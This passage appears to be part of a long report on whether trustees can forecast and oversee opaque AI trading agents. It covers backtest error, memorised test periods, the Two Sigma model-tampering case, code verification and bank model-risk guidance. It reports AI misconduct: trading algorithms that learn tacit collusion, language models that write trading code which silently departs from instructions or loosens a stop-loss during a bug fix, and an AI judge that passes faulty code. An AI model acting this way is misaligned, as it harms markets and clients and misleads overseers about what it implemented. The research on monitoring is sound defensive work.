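Returns are much harder to forecast than volatility because estimating their average precisely takes many years of data. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of the average annual return (the typical size of the error due to chance) is the annual volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. For a fund with 12 per cent volatility and five years of data, the standard error is 12/√5, or about 5.4 percentage points, which is larger than the endowment's whole target of 5 per cent above inflation. Using daily instead of monthly data over the same period doesn't reduce this error.

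Daily data do help with volatility. The standard error of a volatility estimate is roughly the volatility divided by √(2n), where n is the number of returns. Five years have about 1,260 trading days, so at 12 per cent volatility the error is about 0.24 points. The trustees can therefore use the same backtest to judge whether the agent would have stayed under their 12 per cent volatility ceiling much more precisely than whether it would have met their return target. They would need 23 years of data to distinguish a true return of 5 points a year from zero by two standard errors. Real volatility comes in bursts, so the formula understates the error, but the volatility estimate would still be more precise than the return estimate.

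Competition widens the gap, because rivals can trade away a strategy's profit but have no reason to trade away its volatility.

Backtests predict some of a strategy's exposures, meaning how much it gains or loses when the market or some group of shares moves, but not others. In the bank study, strategies that traded on currency interest rates or on share volatility kept the exposures their backtests had shown. Strategies that were supposed to buy cheap shares had a clear exposure to them in the backtest but none once they were live, so a trustee who bought one for that style would not have got it.

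Language-model agents show a similar pattern. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade 56 large American shares in simulations of 2020, 2022 and 2026. The models ranged from a very small open one to mid-size commercial ones, so the strongest current models might do better. In 91 runs, none earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposures would explain. Two runs of the same model in the same market, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so the trustees can't use a single backtest to establish even what such an agent would have earned in the past.

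Wang could still learn much about how the agents behaved. All five models that traded more than a few times were more likely to buy shares with good news, although good news did not predict the following week's returns. In the 2020 crash, the agents cut shares from an average of 69 per cent of their portfolios at the market's peak to 14 per cent at its low, and were back to only 42 per cent by the end of June. When Wang told one OpenAI model to hold 30 per cent cash in uncertain or falling markets, the proportion of its portfolio in shares fell in all six paired runs, by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 percentage points.

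These are the kind of conditional forecasts the trustees lacked when they couldn't read the agent's rules. The trustees have some reason to expect that an agent like this would sell in a panic and buy back late, and that telling it to hold cash would change how much it held in shares. Wang obtained this evidence by replaying the simulations and varying the instructions, without interpreting the models' internals. A vendor who provides only a Sharpe ratio leaves out most of this information.

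The trustees could likewise backtest the agent under each of their two drafts and calculate, for every September in the simulation, how much of the fund it could have sold within a month. If one draft repeatedly left too little for the scholarships, that would be decent evidence against it, because the portfolio's composition depends much less on luck than its return does. Any backtest that records holdings contains the data for this calculation, but no standard summary statistic shows the result.

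Rare losses are harder to predict. If the agent sells insurance against a market crash that comes on average once in 20 years, a ten-year backtest has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no such crash, and so not showing the risk. The correction for skewness doesn't help in that case, because the returns in the sample aren't skewed. The trustees could run the agent on invented prices that include a crash, which would reveal the danger but not how likely a crash is.

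### Prices that would have been different

A backtest replays past prices, so it leaves out how the strategy's own orders would have changed them. This omission matters a great deal for a fund that accounts for much of the day's trading, though hardly at all for someone buying a hundred shares of a large company.

Careful backtests deduct an estimated cost for the effect of each order on the price. Wang's simulation, for example, includes a charge equal to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of average daily volume. If volatility is 2 per cent a day and the order is 1 per cent of average daily volume, the charge is 0.2 per cent. Such formulas describe average conditions, and if the E-Mini sale did help to set off the 2010 flash crash, they would have missed its most important effect.

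Other traders also react, and no formula based on order size will predict how. They may copy the strategy, trade against it, or hold the same positions and all sell at once, as quantitative funds did in August 2007. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied trading algorithms that learn to hold back from competing with each other without being told to.

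Dou and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, occasionally tries one at random, and after each round moves that order's estimate towards the result. It receives no information about who the other traders are. In the baseline simulations, two such algorithms receive the true value of an asset and trade it alongside people who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore news, and a market maker who sets the price. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only after neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

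A simplified version of their model shows how much the algorithms can gain if both buy less. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit that either algorithm buys raises the price by $1. If each buys the amount that is best for itself given the other's order, both buy 4 units. The price rises by $8, and each makes 4 × $4 = $16. If both buy 3 instead, the price rises by only $6 and each makes $18. But if one then buys 4.5, it makes $20.25 and the other makes only $13.50. Traders who care only about the current round will therefore go back to buying 4.

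The algorithms nonetheless learned to hold back, and made more than the competitive profit across a wide range of settings. When prices were informative, they traded cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. A large move usually meant that one of them had bought more than its share, so the aggressive trading worked as a punishment, although nobody had programmed it.

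When random trading dominated prices, the algorithms also came to collude, but through a flaw in how they learn. If a large order loses heavily through bad luck, the algorithm sharply lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops using it, so the estimate never gets corrected. If an order does well through good luck, the algorithm keeps using it until the inflated estimate falls to a realistic level. Over time the algorithms stop placing large orders, and each profits because the others trade in smaller amounts. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". Both routes to collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

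Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means having a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. That objection is reasonable and could matter in court, but it doesn't change the forecasting problem, because the outcome depended on how the algorithms responded to each other. A better reason for caution is that the experiments used very simple programs in an artificial market, and some took billions of rounds to settle. They show that profit-seeking algorithms can learn this behavior, but they don't show how often real funds do so.

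The simplified market shows how a backtest goes wrong. Suppose a vendor has price records from a time when both algorithms were buying 3 units each, and uses them to test a bolder version of its own algorithm that buys 4.5. At the recorded prices, the bolder version makes $27. Correctly including the larger order's effect on the price reduces that to $20.25. Once the other algorithm responds by trading aggressively, both end up buying 4 units and making $16 each, less than the $18 the vendor started with. The vendor can't learn this from past data, because the other algorithm's recorded orders were responses to the old version.

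The vendor could simulate the other traders too, as hedge funds sometimes do to train trading algorithms. The forecast would then depend on guessing which traders the agent will encounter, and those traders may also be using opaque strategies.

### When the model has already seen the test period

A backtest assumes that the strategy uses no information from after the dates it is tested on. A rule written in 2015 meets this condition when it is tested on 2020. But if a language model's training data runs to 2025, it includes accounts of the crash of March 2020, the recovery, and which companies did well out of it. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) notes that the usual safeguards control the model's inputs, so they do nothing about information stored in its weights.

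Wang measured this by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual movements was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The model got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

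Memory doesn't explain everything a model gets right. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) had a language model predict companies' capital spending from transcripts. After the training cutoff, the date at which the training data end, the accuracy that came from memorised outcomes disappeared, but the forecasts still had some predictive value. A backtest on the period before the cutoff mixes memory with the predictive ability the trustees are paying for.

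The deflated Sharpe ratio does not protect against strategies that use future data. Gençay deliberately included one such strategy, and its Sharpe ratio of 35 easily passed the statistical tests. The tests are designed to rule out luck, but this result came from access to future data.

Leaks can also come from how a backtest matches news to prices. Many backtests match them by date, so a headline published at 4:05 p.m. counts as known when the market closed at 4:00. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule made 0.32 per cent per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07 per cent per trade when they were matched by the minute of publication and trades were made at the next opening.

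Another common mistake is to test on companies chosen because they are large today. Wang's 56 shares, held in equal amounts, would have returned 40.1 per cent in 2020, against 17.2 per cent for a fund tracking the S&P 500. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading-agent systems and found that 48 reported controls for this problem, 50 splitting their data in time order, and 47 explicit trading costs.

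One remedy for the memory problem is to disguise the historical data. Wang replaced company names with codes, removed dates and rescaled prices, which makes the data harder for a model to recognise. The panic selling in 2020 occurred in these disguised runs. It would have been a less useful warning, or might not have appeared at all, if the agents had known which crash they were in and how it ended.

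The cleaner remedy is to test only on data from after the training cutoff. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a benchmark that did this with large American stocks from March to July 2025, and most agents failed to beat buying and holding. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) reports that a model's knowledge can effectively end months before the cutoff its vendor gives. In that case, testing only after the vendor's date is safe but discards months of uncontaminated data, of which testers have very few.

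An agent whose model has a cutoff in January 2026 had at most about ten months of clean data by the end of that November. Over roughly a year, the standard error of the skill estimates in Wang's runs was typically 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would have had to beat the return expected from its exposures by about 14 points a year to distinguish its skill from luck. Trustees who insist on clean data would have to wait decades to be confident about a 5-point return, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then. Estimating volatility takes much less time. Six months of daily returns are enough to estimate a volatility of 12 per cent to within about 0.8 points, though the estimate holds for the next six months only if they are no more volatile than the last.

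## Whether the strategy that runs is the one that was approved

A forecast from a backtest is only useful if the vendor keeps running the strategy it tested. The strategy can change at each of the steps that turn it into orders. Someone describes it in words, and a programmer, or increasingly a language model, turns the description into code. The code uses parameters, such as the largest position allowed, which firms often store separately so that staff can adjust them without rewriting the program. The program then reads live prices and sends orders to a broker.

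Suppose the endowment's trustees have thought of the scholarships, and the vendor now promises in its description that the agent will keep 20 per cent of the fund in assets it can sell within a month. The code might check how easily an asset sells only on the day the agent buys it. Or the code might be fine, but someone at the vendor lowers the minimum from 20 per cent to 2. The description stays the same in both cases, but the trustees' forecast about September is wrong.

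A forecast can't account for errors or changes introduced after the step it was based on. Trustees who rely on the description are therefore exposed to every error or change made after it was written. A backtest of the finished program would capture the faulty check on assets, because the simulation would run the same code, but it can't capture a parameter change that somebody makes the following spring.

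### Fourteen models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that uses models to predict how securities will perform and to trade on those predictions. In January 2025 it settled charges by the SEC, the American securities regulator, that it had failed to address known weaknesses in those models (SEC, 2025). Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

According to the order, the firm's process for approving models relied on documents that the modeller wrote. The firm stored some model parameters where staff could change them without review. Employees had recognised vulnerabilities in the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Its ticket system recorded changes, but nobody had to review the entries.

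Between November 2021 and August 2023, one modeller at Two Sigma made unauthorised changes to fourteen live models. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they would have otherwise, and others about $165 million less. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate violation of whistleblower rules.

The SEC later sued the modeller, whom it named as Jian Wu in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). It alleged that Wu told the firm the models were producing unique forecasts, when the changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The alleged motive was higher pay. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York brought criminal charges the same day and described Wu as a fugitive in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged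 With Securities And Wire Fraud*.

Copying between models can change a fund's strategy even if every copied forecast is a good one. Suppose a fund averages the forecasts of ten models, giving each a tenth of the weight. If three of the models start copying a fourth, that model's forecast gets 40 per cent of the weight, and the fund makes a much more concentrated bet than its managers intended, although they still see ten models on the list. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

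When the managers approved a model, they could predict roughly how it would behave, provided the modeller's documents were accurate. Someone independent of the modeller could have checked the documents by rebuilding or testing the model, which is part of what bank regulators call effective challenge. Once the model was live, the managers' forecast held only until someone changed the parameters. After that, the approval documents described an earlier version of the model, not the one making the trades.

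In 2019 they had good reason to expect that someone could alter a live model without the firm noticing, though they could not have known which employee would change which model, or what it would do to a particular client's returns. That rough forecast would have been enough to justify restricting access to the parameters, a step that doesn't require understanding a model's strategy.

The $400 million in gains is as much a problem for the managers as the $165 million in losses, because they hadn't chosen either result. Since the gains were larger than the losses, a manager who looked only at the total would have had no reason to worry.

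Wu replied that changing models without approval was common practice and that weak controls caused the losses, ThinkAdvisor reported in *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). If such changes were common, the firm's managers' forecasts might have been out of date for other models too.

### Code that runs but does something else

A strategy can also go wrong without anyone changing it after approval. A silent failure is a program that runs without error but does not behave as instructed. *MintEval* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) measured how often language models write such programs when someone describes a trading strategy to them.

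They generated 800 trading programs from a library of building blocks, such as buy signals and rules for sizing positions and cutting losses. A language model then rewrote each program as a message of roughly 100 words in traders' slang. The model under test received only this message and a guide to the software, and had to write a program from them.

Wang and colleagues ran the original and the new program on the same two years of bitcoin prices, split into 15-minute intervals called bars, with the same trading costs. At the end of every bar, each program output a target position from −1 (betting fully on a fall) to 1 (betting fully on a rise). The score is the share of bars on which the two targets matched, excluding bars on which neither program held or targeted a position. If both programs are idle for 900 bars out of 1,000 and agree on half of the rest, they agree 95 per cent of the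 time overall but score 50 per cent.

This score does not include profit, because a program with a mistake can still make money. A program that runs but scores below 90 per cent counts as a silent failure.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the only frontier model in the study, attempted 200 of the tasks. It reproduced 57.5 per cent of the strategies exactly and failed silently on 27.5 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent scored at least 90 per cent but did not match on every bar. All 200 programs ran, so the user would have seen no error messages. A cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, reproduced 8.5 per cent of the same strategies exactly and failed silently on 71 per cent.

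The weaker models mostly understood what the trader wanted. When Wang and colleagues gave them a menu of the building blocks, three of the four identified about 94 per cent of the details correctly. The researchers did not give Opus 5.5 this test. But among working programs for which the model had identified every detail, 79 per cent were still silent failures. The models had trouble with information a program must store from one bar to the next, such as its purchase price.

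One reported mistake was a stop-loss whose threshold moved when it should have stayed fixed. Suppose the trustees approve a rule to sell any share that closes 10 per cent below its purchase price. The agent buys a share at $50, so it should sell at a close of $45 or less. If the share loses 2 per cent a day, a correct program sells on the sixth day at about $44.30. A faulty program that measures the 10 per cent from the previous day's close never sells, because no single day's fall is large enough. After 20 days the agent still owns the share, which is worth about $33.40.

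If the share dropped 15 per cent overnight instead, both programs would sell. A backtest over years with sudden crashes but few long declines might therefore fail to reveal the fault. The trustees' prediction would be wrong even though they fully understood the simple rule they had read.

Silent departures from the approved strategy make a forecast less reliable. Suppose the trustees can tell which of their two draft mandates is harmful three times in four, as long as the program follows the draft. If the program silently departs from the draft 27.5 per cent of the time, and their forecast is then no better than a coin flip, they will be right 0.725 × 0.75 + 0.275 × 0.5 ≈ 68 per cent of the time. Even a perfect forecast of the approved strategy would be right only about 86 per cent of the time. When the hidden harm was 30, the trustees had to be right more than nine times in ten before an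 opaque strategy beat one they understood. In that case they would do better to refuse the opaque strategy, however well they could predict the approved version, assuming the simpler one runs as written.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, since a program that trades differently on a tenth of its bars may still do what the trustees care about. The 27.5 per cent is also specific to this experiment, which covers one instrument over one period, with one attempt per task, and uses random combinations of building blocks rather than strategies written by real traders. The 90 per cent threshold is a convention. Opus 5.5 also helped write the library and the software guide, which may have made the tasks easier for it.

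Some mismatches may also come from ambiguous instructions. Wang and colleagues tried to exclude these by having another language model reconstruct each strategy from its message, but they accept that some ambiguity may remain. The model isn't entirely to blame for such mismatches, but that makes little difference to the trustees, who still predict from one reading while the program implements the other.

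### Approval by reading

The obvious way to catch a silent failure is to read the code, and firms increasingly have another language model do this. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model judge to review programs written for 400 strategy descriptions, mostly from Reddit and other websites. The judge read only programs that had no syntax errors, completed a backtest and made at least one trade. It checked whether each program used the indicators in the description, implemented the main rules for buying and selling, and was relevant to the task rather than a generic template.

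The best models passed all four stages 70 to 76 per cent of the time on their first attempt. When they could use feedback to correct their programs, they passed 95 to 98 per cent of the time, which makes the problem seem nearly solved.

Wang and colleagues gave the same judge, with its prompt unchanged, the programs from their own experiment. It passed all 200 programs by Opus 5.5, including the 55 silent failures, and all 120 silent failures by GPT-5.4-mini that it read. When Wang and colleagues paired seven instructions with code for a different kind of strategy, the judge rejected all seven. It therefore detected the wrong kind of strategy but missed errors in how programs implemented the right one.

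The judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model than Opus 5.5, and a stronger model might have caught some of these mistakes. The experiment also didn't include human reviewers. Still, the result is a serious problem for any approval process that stops once a reader agrees that the code resembles the description. Two Sigma's reviewers were even further removed from the code, since they relied on what the modeller had written about the model.

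Even code that matches its description may not produce the promised results. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which audits agents as they trade, describes their earlier study, *FIDES*, which compared the written description, code and historical backtest results of each of 40 generated strategies. They scored separately whether the code agreed with the description and whether the results agreed with the claims. For example, a strategy might be described as keeping the fund's drawdown below 15 per cent by selling after a 10 per cent fall. The code could implement the selling rule perfectly and the backtest could still show a drawdown of 30 per cent, because the agent keeps buying new shares that also fall. The trustees would miss this if they only compared the code with the description.

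### Running the program against a reference

In *MintEval*, a correct program existed before the instruction did. The trustees have no such reference, but they can get one by having two people write the program separately from the same description. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this method in *BacktestBench* for the part of their software that calculates returns, drawdowns and similar statistics. Two engineers each implemented it without seeing the other's work, and the team accepted the result only when both versions gave identical outputs on ten randomly chosen sets of market data.

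If two programs each had an independent 27.5 per cent chance of being a silent failure, both would be wrong about 7.6 per cent of the time, and even then they would agree only if they made the same mistake. However, two programs by the same language model are unlikely to be independent, and an ambiguous description could mislead two different authors in the same way. If the programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the description is unclear, and the trustees can find out which before any money is at risk.

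The comparison covers only situations that occur in the test data, so *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) treats the presence of a rule in the code and evidence that the rule ever took effect as separate findings. In one example, a strategy was supposed to select no shares on days when none passed its liquidity and trend filters. This rule and the strategy's three other requirements were all in the code, but the run supported only the other three. It covered 500 securities over 90 trading days and gave no evidence of a day when every share failed the filters, so the rule may never have applied.

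The rules that matter most to the trustees may be of this kind. For example, ten years of prices might never trigger an instruction about what to do when a large bank fails. Invented data are more useful here than they were for forecasting returns, because the trustees can compare two programs without knowing how likely a bank failure is. They only need prices that trigger the rule to see whether both programs do the same thing.

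### Recording what changes

A program that passes this comparison can still change later, sometimes because of a repair. In *SysTradeBench*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 language models to turn 12 strategies into code and then correct the code over several rounds. One problem they describe is "silent semantic drift during bug fixes", in which a model alters the strategy while correcting something else. For instance, a model asked to fix a crash in the stop-loss calculation might do so by loosening the stop-loss.

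Cao and colleagues made this harder by freezing each strategy's rules and parameters in a file and computing its hash, a short string that in practice changes whenever the file's contents do. Models could change at most 50 lines per repair and had to preserve the frozen rules, which came with tests of the program's behaviour. Every program also had to keep logs connecting each signal to a risk check, an order, a position and a profit or loss.

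The same technique would work on stored parameters. If a vendor hashed a live model's parameters every morning and compared the result with the hash from the day of approval, it would discover a change within a day. The vendor wouldn't know whether the change was harmful, but it would know that the old forecast might no longer apply. The approved hash has to be kept out of reach of anyone who can edit the parameters, or they could replace both.

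A hash of the frozen rules cannot reveal whether the code follows them. The faulty stop-loss would have the same hash every morning.

Keeping records matters more when the agent itself proposes changes. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent that reviews the day's events each night and suggests revisions to its strategies. Each strategy is a readable file containing the reason for a position, the rules for entering and leaving it, and how much the agent may do without asking. The system saves every version in a history that it can add to but not overwrite, and shows the same text to the agent and its human operator. Proposed revisions wait in a queue for approval before they take effect.

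This system links each recorded change to a decision about it, whereas a ticket at Two Sigma could record a change that nobody had reviewed. But an agent that proposes revisions every night could produce hundreds a year. If the operator approves them without working out what they would do, the history will be accurate, but nobody will have predicted the consequences of the strategies it records.

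### Comparing live behaviour with expected behaviour

The last check compares what the agent did with what the approved strategy would have done. At the end of each day, the trustees' adviser could run a saved copy of the approved program on that day's prices and the portfolio's opening positions, and compare its orders with the ones the live agent sent. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, any unexplained difference means that the code, the parameters or the data have changed. The adviser can do this without understanding the strategy, but needs a copy of the program, which a secretive vendor may refuse to provide.

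Without a copy of the approved strategy, an investor can still check whether the agent's behaviour has the intended properties. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that, according to the authorities, the scheme at Two Sigma failed after employees noticed that some models were more strongly correlated than they expected. Wu then allegedly made further changes to hide the correlation.

Correlations are good to monitor because they can be detected quickly. If two models' daily forecasts are independent from one day to the next, the standard error of their correlation over 20 trading days is about 0.22 when the true correlation is near zero. Two supposedly unrelated models with a correlation of 0.9 would stand out within a month. By contrast, distinguishing a 5-point annual profit from zero took 23 years of returns. An insider who knows which statistic the firm watches can try to keep it looking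 normal, but this is much harder when the firm compares every order.

Comparing orders also assumes that the strategy behaves consistently, which it may not when a language model makes each trading decision directly. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) found that such agents varied greatly from run to run and took inconsistent sequences of actions even with settings meant to make the model's output deterministic. An adviser who replayed the day with such an agent would find differences even if nobody had changed anything.

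The adviser could replay the day 20 times and check whether the live agent falls within the usual range. If the replays put between 60 and 70 per cent of the fund in shares and the live agent has 35 per cent, something has probably changed. A smaller change could easily go unnoticed because the replays themselves vary.

*AlphaForgeBench* instead has the model write a program, then tests that program in a backtest with no randomness of its own. Successive requests to the model may still produce different programs, but the trustees can choose one and keep it. They can then replay that fixed strategy exactly, although the agent can't respond to anything its program doesn't cover. Since a language model wrote the program, the trustees still have to check it for silent failures.

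## What model risk management guidance asks of a bank

Trustees who can't assess an agent themselves can ask someone other than the vendor to do it. Banks have checked their own models for decades under written guidance from their supervisors, and this guidance is a useful source on how much an independent check should be able to predict.

The best-known version is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued together in April 2011. Its name comes from the letter that introduced it, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted it with minor changes, and the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains the full text. The guidance doesn't apply to colleges, but a bank might run the agent on the trustees'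 behalf, and SR 11-7 lists managing client assets among the uses of models.

### Errors, misuse and who can object

SR 11-7 defines a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into numerical estimates. A program that estimates a business's chance of defaulting on a loan qualifies because its output is a number, even if one of its inputs is a loan officer's opinion of the management. The endowment's agent is harder to classify because it produces orders rather than estimates. Any forecasts of returns inside it would count if somebody could isolate them. The agencies wanted a "rigorous control process" even for methods outside the definition.

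Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. A model can be wrong because of bad data, a mistaken theory or a fault in the code, such as the one that kept the stop-loss from selling. Misuse means applying a sound model to a situation it doesn't suit.

The scholarship case is mostly a problem of misuse. An agent that puts half a fund into assets that take a year to sell may suit an investor who won't need the money for 20 years, but not a college with bills every September. A validator who looked only for errors might find none, even though the college would run out of cash.

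The agencies' guiding principle for managing model risk is effective challenge. This means critical review by people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers should not be people who built the model or who gain from its approval. They need the technical skill to criticise it and enough standing in the bank for managers to act on their findings. The agencies suggest judging influence by whether validation has led the bank to change its models.

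Complaints from a model's users are a weak check on it, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. They may even conclude that a model is safe because it has been making money. The unauthorised changes at Two Sigma made money for some funds, which users are unlikely to complain about.

A bank that rents a language model can have independent, expert validators, and so meet the first two conditions, but still fail on influence. The validators can't get an AI company to retrain a model for one client. They can have the bank change the agent's instructions, restrict its access, or stop using it.

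### What a bank has to predict

Validation in SR 11-7 means checking that a model performs as expected, in line with its design objectives and business uses, so someone must know what to expect before the check begins. Validation has three parts, and a model that estimates the risk of default on small-business loans can illustrate the kind of expectation each part needs.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators review the theory, data and assumptions behind the model's design, then make small changes to its inputs to see whether the output stays within an expected range. Before raising a borrower's debts by a tenth, for example, they might write down that an estimated default risk of 2 per cent should rise to between 2.1 and 2.5 per cent. If the estimate falls, or jumps to 10 per cent, they look for the reason. They also try extreme inputs, and change several inputs at once to find unexpected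 interactions. These checks require forecasts of what the model will do if the facts change, which the trustees can no longer make when a strategy is opaque.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins using the model. Staff check that the data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They record overrides, where a loan officer ignores the model, because frequent or successful overrides suggest that the model needs work. They can also benchmark the model by comparing its estimates with another model's. Here the bank predicts that the model will keep working until some recognisable condition changes. If the bank built the model on firms with sales below $10 million, it should expect worse estimates for larger firms and notice when such firms start applying.

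Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2 per cent risk of default, the bank should expect 20 defaults. If the model is right and defaults are independent, the number will fall between about 11 and 29 in 95 per cent of cases, so 45 defaults would be strong evidence against the model. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so a realistic range would be wider. The bank has to predict how often borrowers will default and how far the results could differ from that by chance, but not which borrowers will default.

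In SR 11-7, "back-testing" is a form of outcomes analysis that compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period not used to develop the model. It differs from the backtests that trading vendors advertise. The agencies consider testing on data the developers set aside to be part of development, and they explicitly reject it as a substitute for back-testing. A vendor's simulated record, however careful, would therefore count as evidence from the developer. The trustees would still need somebody to compare forecasts with outcomes once the agent was running.

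### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve distributed as SR 26-2. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes it as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach.

The definition of a model is now narrower. It requires a model to be "complex" and excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The selling program from the 2010 flash crash probably isn't a model under this definition. It may not have been one under SR 11-7 either, since it calculated how much to sell and didn't estimate anything.

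SR 26-2 also defines model risk in terms of financial consequences, whereas SR 11-7 included damage to a bank's reputation. The new wording is less useful to a trustee whose main worry is that the agent will buy tobacco shares.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many complex models may also need it. The Federal Reserve had intended SR 11-7 for every bank it supervised, with effort scaled to the bank's size and use of models.

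Banks of any size now risk less by ignoring the guidance, because SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. The FDIC's announcement, *Agencies revise interagency model risk management guidance* (2026), rules out criticism only for non-compliance "alone". A footnote in SR 26-2 explains that supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that validated nothing would be safe from criticism until the consequences became serious, so the lack of a forecast might be discovered too late to prevent them.

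SR 26-2 also drops the expectation in SR 11-7 that banks review each model at least once a year. The timing now depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it, provided the bank gives closer attention to the model's limitations and considers extra controls.

For opaque strategies, the most important change is to conceptual soundness. The agencies now accept that reviewing a model's theory may be less practical for some models than other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". An interpretability measure might show that a borrower's existing debts account for 40 per cent of the variation in a neural network's estimates. A validator can learn a lot from this figure, but it only describes how the network behaves on the data it was given. A theory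 about why indebted firms default is stronger because it gives some reason to expect the same relationship in a recession that the data don't include.

### Where this leaves AI agents

None of these allowances covers the endowment's agent, because the agencies put generative and agentic AI outside the scope of SR 26-2. They explain in a footnote that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and add that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. The guidance still covers AI models that neither generate content nor act as agents, such as a neural network that scores loan applications.

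A bank has detailed guidance for a model that recommends trades to a human, but only a footnote for an agent that places them. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, concludes that every existing part of a bank's governance, from procurement to internal audit, will have to fill the gap. It suggests that a bank is ready if it can name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. Wanting this is sensible, but a bank could pass the test even if that person had no idea what the agent would do.

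In its bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". In June, the consultancy Protiviti (2026) still described the request as forthcoming, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that supervisors had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Harker (2026) argued that month in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. Pape's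 *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) says that federal agencies spent the year putting AI agents outside their guidance, whereas state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, set out five principles in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. They apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A British bank comes under SS1/23 because the PRA already relies on its models, whereas the American threshold mostly reflects size. The first principle is to identify models and classify their risk. The consultancy Grant Thornton notes in *Model risk management working with third party vendors* that a firm must first establish whether a vendor's product meets the firm's definition of a model. Whether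 an AI agent meets that definition could be disputed.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for the systems that SR 26-2 had left out, and announced it on its website as *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what the law had called artificial intelligence, together with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the term includes ordinary customer-service chatbots.

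The framework creates no new obligations, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework is still the most direct evidence of what a federal examiner might ask about an agent.

Its overarching principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use of AI by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by how much the system may do without anyone's approval. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The flash crash supports this ordering if the 75,000-contract sale helped to cause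 it, because a one-line rule with permission to sell $4.1 billion of futures carried out that sale.

With this approach, an examiner who can't forecast an agent's strategy can still learn a good deal about the worst the agent could do from its permissions alone. If the endowment's agent can trade one $200 million account and can't borrow, sell short or write insurance, it can't lose more than $200 million, whatever its strategy. But both of the trustees' draft mandates would have the same permissions and therefore the same worst case, so the classification wouldn't help to choose between them.

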